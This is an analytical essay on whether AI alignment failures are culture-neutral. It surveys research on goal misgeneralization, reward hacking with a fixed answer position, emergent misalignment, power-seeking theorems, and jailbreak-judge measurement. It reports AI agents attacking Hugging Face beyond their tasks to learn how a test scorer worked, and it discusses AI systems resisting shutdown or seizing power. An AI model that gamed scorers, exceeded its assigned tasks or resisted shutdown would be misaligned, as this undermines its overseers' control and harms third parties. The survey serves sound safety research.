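Choosing between Borda count and majority rule is part of deciding what to reward, but a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward was correct for every training example. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. It is the neutralist's strongest example, because its definition does not mention harm and its best-known experiments use simple video games.

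*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. "Capable" means roughly that a better prompt or a little more training would quickly get the system to do the task well. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer could see it as a good way of achieving that goal, so the definition does not require the system to want anything. A robot that falls over in an unfamiliar room has failed to generalise, but it has not misgeneralised its goal, because falling over serves no particular goal. A capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one, and might seek power to achieve that goal.

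"Intended" is the only word in the definition that depends on what anybody wants, and the intended goal need not be a good one. Shah and colleagues take it to be whatever the training score measures. Suppose a thief trains a robot to steal wallets, and every wallet in training is leather. If the robot then ignores a nylon wallet and steals leather shoes, a police officer can agree with the thief that its goal has misgeneralised.

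### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

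The agent might have been running to the wall rather than simply running right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Another part of the same program estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. This part and the part that chose the agent's moves had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

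Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. Their method compares how well an agent's path fits two hypotheses, that the agent is pursuing some reward and that it is following a fixed routine. They tested it on a small grid after moving the goal. One policy went to the goal's new position and another went to the old one. The method gave both a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a reward, and gave 0.07 to a policy that got stuck. The measure therefore does not distinguish the success from the misgeneralization; only the choice of reward does.

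### True goals and proxy goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of goal misgeneralization. Its main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The *true goal* is to reach the cheese, and the *proxy goal* is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level cannot discourage the proxy goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than an amount C, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

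Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share once the mouse is in use. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training can produce a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal but loses more than βC of the true reward in use. For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is less than ε. If 90% of the levels it meets in use are distinguishing and C is 0.5, it will lose more than 0.45. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a mouse.

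The second theorem is about a different training method, *minimax regret*. A policy's *regret* in a level is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels where the mouse's regret is greatest, and the mouse trains to keep that regret small. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels where the cheese is far from the corner. A policy whose greatest regret is within ε of the ideal loses at most ε in use, whatever mixture of levels it meets. The proof assumes that the developers can train in distinguishing levels and have a reliable reward there.

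The experiments used three grid games and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training misgeneralised until α reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided this at 1%. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested. Developers usually cannot calculate the best possible reward and have to estimate it from past attempts. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one method that relied on such estimates performed worse than ordinary training, because high scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are rare.

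### Exchanging the goals

A second team might want its CoinRun agent to finish levels, and use the coin only to mark the finish. In training, its agent receives reward at the same moments as the first team's, so the two teams get identical agents if they use the same random settings. If somebody then moves the coins, both agents run past them to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization only for the first team, because the second team's agent still does what that team wanted.

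Langosco and colleagues make one of their verdicts conditional on what the agent was meant to do. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They call this misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues hold for any pair of goals, so they remain true if the corner is the true goal and the cheese is the proxy. But the values of α and β may change, because the definition of a distinguishing level is not symmetrical. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner picks up the cheese on its way and does as well as possible by both goals, while a mouse heading for the cheese may stop there and never reach the corner. This level therefore distinguishes the goals only if the corner is the true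 one.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. This condition is symmetrical between the goals. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the goals diverge widely outside training, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training. "Wrong" means only that the agent does very badly by the objective used in training.

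Their main concern is honesty. Suppose engineers train a system to report whether code is correct, and their labels are always right. The system might learn to do this, or it might learn to predict what the engineers would say. The two systems would give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to notice. Most developers would want the first system, but a company that wanted to know which bugs its reviewers would miss could use the second.

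If the team had intended the other goal, the training data would still have fitted both goals, but the system's behavior would no longer count as a failure. Which goal the team intended is still a matter of fact, as it was in the thief example.

Minimax regret training also requires a developer to specify the target. With a reward for reaching the corner, the same procedure would train the mouse to ignore cheese elsewhere in the maze. This is about as close as the evidence comes to supporting Gabriel's simple thesis, since one method can be applied to any goal that a developer can write as a reward. Judging by the game of keys and chests, though, the method may not work equally well for every goal.

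### Language models with an answer key

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% correct and chose A 94% of the time, while a copy trained on shuffled answers got 82% correct and chose A 26% of the time. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 mostly did not learn the shortcut of choosing A.

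Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. The measured rate depended on the checking method. For one Qwen model, a program that compared the final number in the model's reasoning with the correct one found this in 19% of cases, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. But "unintended" behavior was easy to define, because every problem had a known answer.

Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. One model chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts when it was labelled A, and never when it was labelled B. Someone who had seen only the first arrangement might have concluded that training on mathematics had made the model more likely to choose harm.

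Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without any further training. They gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask for two unknown values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Their prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, so recognizing that the question was unwanted didn't require a theory of value.

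Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) carried out this exchange of goals in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because the model now answered as Alice. When they rewarded answers to B questions instead, the model answered as Bob. The experiment shows that the same mechanism can produce opposite failures, but not how often such failures arise naturally, because the researchers had built in both characters.

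### Language models without one

Most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a list of correct answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters would have preferred the advice on theft, the model had learned the goal they rewarded, and this was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have preferred such answers and others would not. Shah and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether this is a case of goal misgeneralization.

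Which goal a model learns matters more when societies might choose different ones. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to explain test results, and in every training conversation the person asking is the patient. "Tell the patient" and "tell whoever asks" fit the data equally well. Once the chatbot is in use, a son asks about his mother's scan, and it tells him she has cancer. A hospital that treats results as the patient's private business will call this a failure, while one where relatives normally hear bad news first may call it correct. If the developers never thought about relatives, the chatbot didn't violate any intention of theirs, so someone has to decide afterwards what it should have done.

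Shah and colleagues discuss keeping every goal that fits the training data and asking a person when those goals disagree, which would at least expose the problem. The son's question would then go to a member of staff, whose answer would probably depend on the hospital. Minimax regret training would not settle the matter, because it depends on the reward being reliable in exactly these cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the reward may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in those situations.

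Much recent work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then told some users to electrocute themselves. Unlike in CoinRun, the training examples themselves showed bad behavior, but they too were consistent with more than one goal, since the aim could be only to write insecure code or to do harm in general.

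These studies usually have a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100, and count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30. In one widely used prompt, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces, 0 means "completely misaligned with human values". The prompt does not specify which humans, and the verdict is a mixed claim.

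An effect can keep the same direction when the cut-off changes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a further stage of training reduced measured misalignment in over 96% of 75 runs, whichever cut-off between 20 and 40 the researchers used. Changing the judge makes more difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of answers the highest or lowest possible score, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and their rankings of the answers correlated only moderately (0.60). *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of people who did not know which experiment each answer came from, and found high agreement (0.87 after correction for chance). This is good evidence that the model applied the instructions as those people did, but not that people in another society would write the same instructions.

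Domingues and colleagues replace the single score with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They tested eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Two regulators who cared about different behaviours could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, and separate scores would give each regulator the figures it needed.

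### What the training text contributes

When two goals fit the training examples equally well, the text a language model learned from earlier partly determines which one it learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened such effects but did not remove them.

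Two studies also suggest that emergent misalignment depends on what a model has learned beforehand. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that bad behaviour spread most to questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training examples (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

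Some of this may have nothing to do with values. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

If earlier training text influences which goal a model learns, culture could affect the result, because societies write about different things and associate them differently. The mechanism would still be culture-neutral, since the same theory would explain goal misgeneralization even if it occurred more readily with some societies' text.

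*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists "unpopular aesthetics" among the kinds of training data that have produced emergent misalignment. Perhaps the models had read text that associates unpopular tastes with unpleasant people. But a taste that seems perverse in one country's writing may be ordinary in another's, so the same examples might misalign a model trained on the first country's text but not one trained on the second's. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training otherwise identical models on text from different societies.

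## Loss of control as a failure under most targets

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Calling this a failure is a value judgment, but people who want very different things from AI may all share it, since hardly any society would choose to lose control of its machines. Loss of control might therefore come close to being culture-neutral, though for a different reason than goal misgeneralization, whose definition does not mention harm. Researchers who work on takeover avoidance also argue that systems with very different goals would have reason to resist control, which is a factual claim.

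### Why different goals can favour the same behaviour

Neither a system that aims to praise kings nor one that aims to ridicule them can do its job after somebody switches it off, and both could do more with extra money and computers. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised this observation into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. Some things, such as survival, resources and keeping the same goal, are useful means to almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, the system that praises kings would produce less praise if somebody retrained it to ridicule them, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) suggests that many, if not all, of these means are forms of power.

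An agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs the claim that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, while its defenders mostly support the weaker claims that power is useful to agents or that they would pursue some of it.

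### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. For a fixed environment, it identifies which actions are best under most of the reward functions an agent could have, without assuming any particular goal.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single final state, shutdown. Going right lets it pick any of three other final states. Only the final states carry rewards, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state therefore has a 1/4 chance of carrying the highest reward, so the best state is on the right with probability 3/4. With 99 states on the right, the probability would be 99%.

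The same fraction appears without any random draw. Four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to a state on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count this way, so "most" in their results means most rearrangements of rewards. Their general guarantee is weaker than the example. Under certain conditions, if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, the larger side is best in at least as many rearrangements as the smaller one.

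"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could collect from then on by acting optimally, taken over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a final state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two final states has a power of 2/3. Shutdown leaves an agent with no further choices, so agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them do not resemble the game's own score. More power is not always better, however. In another of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is the best one with a probability of only 1/3, because it is usually a detour.

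The theorem appeals to a neutralist because it covers every alignment target that can be written as a reward on states, so the proof already includes the first step of the substitution test, changing the target. But the targets people would actually choose are a tiny share of these reward functions and may not be typical. If every society insisted on systems that accept shutdown, and developers knew how to build them, the 3/4 figure would not describe any system in use.

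### Whether the theorem predicts anything

Developers do not assign rewards at random. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime. But the extra options do not make him more likely to commit one, because he did not acquire his values by rearranging them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that this may be hard.

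*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) replies that training shapes an agent's goals but leaves some of them undecided. Suppose the agent in the small example never reached any of the four final states during training. All 24 arrangements of the rewards then fit the training data equally well, and 18 of them favour going right. Similarly, the mouse's training fit both seeking the cheese and seeking the corner. The paper proves, under some assumptions, that an agent's goal could change to favour avoiding shutdown without affecting any reward it received in training. But goals that fit the data equally well need not be equally likely. For example, a language model's earlier training text can favour some of them.

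Developers could also penalise power-seeking whenever they notice it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this may fail, because power often produces results that developers reward. A system might learn to seek power only where nobody is watching closely.

The theorem is also about optimal policies, and trained systems rarely act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli therefore considered several ways of making decisions, including some that learn from experience. They found that even without optimal choices, a system's being *retargetable* is enough for a tendency to seek power. Retargetable means roughly that changing a setting, such as the system's goal, can redirect its choices. This answers the objection about optimality but not Thorstad's, because a system that somebody could redirect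 away from shutdown may still have a goal that favours accepting it.

How often agents choose the more powerful option also depends on which goals are common. Tarsney shows this with two kinds of power that are hard to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will take the first option, because the second leaves at least a 1/6 chance of what it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will take the second, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which option an unknown agent will probably take. Tarsney proves that, for this reason,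 no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

Whoever builds the model also partly decides how many states it has. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland offers nine states in which the agent could settle, and the three states on the right stay as they were. The best of the twelve is then in Dreamland with probability 9/12, again 3/4, so most agents would choose Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could plausibly answer that a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the prediction about shutdown relied on that number.

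Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would let the agent have whatever it values most, so most goals would give it a reason to seek that power unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up a great deal. In a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for that much power, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

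An agent can also gain power without taking any from people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

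These doubts make the prediction uncertain, but not dependent on anyone's culture. Whether training produces agents that avoid shutdown is a factual question, and a researcher in any country would have to answer it by studying how training works.

### Who would not call it a failure

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

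Few value systems, if any, would approve of what happened. The developer wanted a fair test, and the victim wanted its computers left alone. The two teams that disagreed about jokes at a king's expense would agree about this. Someone who thinks all data should be free might not mind the break-in, but would still find a test useless if its subjects were trying to fool the scorer. A hostile intelligence service might welcome the damage to an American company, but would presumably be alarmed if its own AI agents began choosing their own targets. The shared wish may therefore be to keep control of one's own systems, and someone with that wish could still be pleased when a rival loses control.

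The attack is also relevant to Thorstad's reply to people who fear badly specified goals. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But the agents in July recognised the limits of their tasks and went beyond them anyway, so knowing a rule is weak evidence that a system will follow it. Still, an attack on one company to understand a test is very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, which is what Thorstad wants evidence of.

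A permanent takeover would be far worse, though Thorstad lists a few views on which a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe. One is that creating additional happy people does not make the world better, another that our descendants might suffer, and a third that our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The first two mainly concern whether future people should exist, so someone who holds either could still object strongly to a machine that killed or ruled the people alive now. Individual philosophers defend these positions, but there is no obvious example of a society that has adopted one as policy. Whether an AI takeover would be a failure therefore depends on values, since it would not be one under a target that favors such successors, but the answer probably does not vary much between cultures.

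### Whose control counts

Agreeing that people should stay in control doesn't settle which people. Suppose a journalist has asked a model to sort 10,000 leaked documents about a government minister, and halfway through someone else orders it to stop. If only the user's orders count, the model will carry on, but it would also carry on for a thief sorting stolen bank details. If the company that built the model has the final say, it can stop the thief, but it can also stop the journalist to avoid a lawsuit, and the public never chose the company. Jha and colleagues mention critics who worry that large companies instil values in models from the top down, when more democratic processes could decide those values.

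An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public, because voters can remove it and the journalist may be able to challenge its order in court. But the minister belongs to that government, and the model's users in other countries have no vote. A party-state, in which one party governs permanently, may also claim to act for the whole people. Its supporters might say that it can restrain companies and plan beyond the next election. But voters there cannot replace the party, and the journalist may have no independent court to appeal to. If a model stops on the party's order, the party would consider it under control, even though the journalist has lost control of it.

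These disagreements also occur within countries. An official and a dissident in the same city may disagree about the party's authority, and two voters in a democracy may disagree about whether to trust a company more than their government. Because constitutions differ, governments would probably name different overseers, but that is only weak evidence of whom their citizens would choose.

Who oversees a model also affects whether better control is an improvement. A training method that makes a model stop whenever its operator tells it to would work as well for a censor as for a hospital. A dissident could agree that an AI takeover would be terrible and still prefer models that sometimes refuse orders. Both could check that a model obeyed 98 of its operator's 100 orders to stop, but the dissident may not want that number to be higher.

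The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack raised the same question on a smaller scale. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It wrote that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent researchers should ideally carry out such investigations, or at least review them. An inspection by invitation may satisfy someone who regards the developer as the rightful overseer, but someone who thinks the public should oversee developers will want inspectors whom the company cannot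 turn away.

People who agree on an overseer still have to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. Suppose an agent does a day's office work in an hour if nobody checks it, but takes the whole day if a person has to approve every step. Suppose also that the checks reduce the chance that it escapes control in a given year from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Two governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to require the checks. One that feared falling behind a rival might accept the larger risk, but that could reflect its strategic position rather than its culture. Similarly, a shortage of doctors could justify releasing a medical chatbot sooner. The risk may also fall on people who don't benefit from the faster work. If a company dropped the checks to please customers in one country, an agent that escaped could do its damage in another.

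## Robustness to bounded changes and robustness relative to a policy

People who disagree about who should oversee a model can still agree on whether it stopped when its operator told it to. Robustness research had an equally clear test of failure when it focused mainly on image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "dog". Much of what a chatbot writes can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers need a policy and a judge to determine whether it has failed.

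### Small changes to a picture

A classifier has *norm-bounded robustness* if its answer stays correct under every change to the picture below a fixed size. Let x be the picture (a list of numbers), f the classifier and y the correct label. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x + d) = y for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Computers usually store a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue. Researchers commonly let each number change by at most 8, written as ε = 8/255, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. Every pixel can change at once, but a person would barely notice.

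Finding the worst possible change is usually infeasible, so researchers instead set upper and lower limits on robustness, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They can search for a change that fools the classifier, which shows that it isn't robust for that picture, or prove that no such change exists. Suppose that for 1,000 pictures the search succeeds on 250 and the proof on 600. The classifier is then robust on between 60% and 75% of the pictures. People can check both figures even if they share no other opinion.

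Labeling the photographs can still require judgment. A government and its opponents would agree on which photographs show cats and which show dogs. But suppose the classifier sorts photographs of crowds into "celebration", "protest" and "riot". The two sides may disagree about the correct label for a photograph, and so about how often the classifier is right. They would still agree on whether its answer changes when the pixels change.

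Choosing the norm also involves judgment. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the norm as a stand-in for visual similarity. Researchers need one because a classifier should change its answer if somebody replaces the cat with a dog. The stand-in is rough, though. The 8/255 rule limits the largest change to any one value, so it allows a faint haze over the whole picture but forbids turning a single black pixel white. Another common norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under that norm, for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the haze has a size of about 12 and the white dot about 1.7. A limit of 2 would allow the dot and forbid the haze, although most people would say both pictures still show the same cat.

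The right size of ε depends on what the classifier is for. On an X-ray, a change of eight levels might erase a faint shadow that a radiologist would want to see, and the correct diagnosis would then change too. This seems to have little to do with culture, since eyesight works in much the same way everywhere and a radiologist in any country would object to losing the shadow.

Rando and colleagues call robustness within the bound necessary but not sufficient, because a classifier that achieves it may still fail when the changes are larger or of another kind. A problem can be close to culture-neutral and still be very hard. Rando and colleagues point out that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

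### Replacing the label with a policy

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so judging whether a model has failed is partly subjective. There is also no natural bound on the input. A large enough change to a picture changes its correct label, but if a chatbot must never explain how to make a nerve agent, it should refuse however the user asks. Researchers therefore cannot exclude any input for being too different. They have little hope of proving that a defence works and struggle to tell whether one defence is better than another.

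The lack of a formal definition doesn't mean that there is no definition at all. Judges in court apply words like "negligent" every day without a formula. A written policy can play the same part here, provided that somebody applies it. Let g be the model, P the policy, J the judge and A the set of prompts under consideration. The model has *policy-relative robustness* if

J(P, x, g(x)) = "complies" for every prompt x in A.

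In practice, researchers try a sample of prompts and report how often the model fails. A replaces the bound in the formula for pictures, P replaces the correct label, and J replaces the comparison of two labels, which a computer could do without understanding either label.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction that matters for the neutrality question, between the judge and the criteria the judge is supposed to apply. If the judge departs from an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, the result contains *measurement error*. If the criteria themselves are a poor account of safety, there is a *conceptual gap*, which a better judge will not close. The paper's example is a rule under which a response is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could agree on the failure rate under this rule, but it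 would not measure safety.

That example shows a risk in giving the field simpler goals. Schwinn and colleagues ask for measurable sub-problems and a separate score for each kind of harm. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never tried to prevent it. An overall score then mixes models whose safeguards failed under pressure with models that did what their developers had allowed. Separate scores would fix this. But a simple, measurable goal may still not be worth measuring, and deciding which goals are worth measuring requires a view about harm.

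Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, come closest to stating the neutrality claim for this field. They write that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, so the technical goal can only be to make models follow whatever values their developers choose. To keep comparisons fair, they want benchmarks to contain only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. They criticise one popular benchmark for including questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places.

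This would make comparisons fairer, but it leaves out the cases on which societies differ. If a model reliably refuses to help with nerve agents, that is little evidence that a developer could get it to refuse jokes about a king as reliably. The advice also relies on developers agreeing, and most well-known developers come from a few countries.

Beyer and colleagues are more persuasive about disagreements that have nothing to do with values. They tested one model several times with the same method, changing only technical details such as the format of the conversation. The model failed on between 71% and 85% of the prompts, and on 47% when they left out its system message, the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation. Small samples add uncertainty. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two laboratories in different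 countries could therefore report quite different figures for the same model without disagreeing about values.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge is another source of such differences. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges that researchers use to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Five are procedures for questioning a language model, and Mu ran all five on the same model so that only the procedures differed. The sixth, HarmBench, is itself a classifier. One of the two test sets contained 330 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People had marked 73 of these (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

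The judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench agreed with those people on 85.5% of the responses. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that never reported a success would have agreed with them on 78%. Two other figures are more informative. *Precision* is the share of the judge's reported successes that people also counted as successes, and it was 64.7%. *Recall* is the share of people's 73 successes that the judge found. Mu gives a combined score, F1, of 69.6%, where

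F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Solving for recall gives about 75%, or 55 of the 73. If those 55 are 64.7% of the successes that the judge reported, it reported about 85. The rest of the table follows:

| | People: success | People: no success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| Judge: no success | 18 | 227 | 245 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | 330 |

The judge would therefore put the success rate at 26% instead of 22%. These figures are fairly close only because the 18 successes it missed partly cancel its 30 false alarms. A developer who trained against this judge could be badly misled. If she changed the model so that it never gave any of the 85 responses the judge had counted as successes, the judge would report no successes. The 18 it missed would remain, and she would have removed 30 responses that people had no objection to. Rando and colleagues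 give a similar warning about defences that filter a model's output in much the same way as the judge assesses it.

The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks a request down into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each of them. Its figures imply that it reported 77 successes, with ten false alarms and six misses. A better procedure thus made 16 mistakes where JailbreakBench's made 48, with the same language model underneath. Someone who thought that the people had been far too strict could still confirm this improvement, since it only concerns how closely each judge matched them. (Both test sets were in English, and each came from the makers of one of the six judges, but JADES also did best on the set that its own makers had not built.)

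However, some differences between the six judges reflect different definitions of success rather than mistakes. JailbreakRadar counts incomplete or fictionalised help as success, while StrongReject rates how specific and convincing the response is. In Mu's other test set, people had sorted 400 responses into failed, partly successful and successful, and Mu counted the partly successful ones as successes. A researcher concerned only with complete answers would have counted them as failures, which would have changed every judge's score.

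Even these disagreements are about how much help is too much, not whether the request was harmful. Mu's comparison cannot show how far people disagree about harmfulness, because the test sets' makers chose requests they considered harmful. To find out what depends on the standard itself, researchers have to keep the response and the judge the same and change the policy.

### When the policy changes

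In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small language models judge records of what AI agents had done, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Under the strict policy, for example, "any violation" might count as unsafe, while under the lenient one only "clear and significant violations" would. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. Weng, Feng and Xie deliberately included many ambiguous records, so fewer verdicts would presumably change in ordinary use. When a verdict changed from unsafe to safe, both verdicts could be correct, because the same action can break a strict rule and comply with a lenient one.

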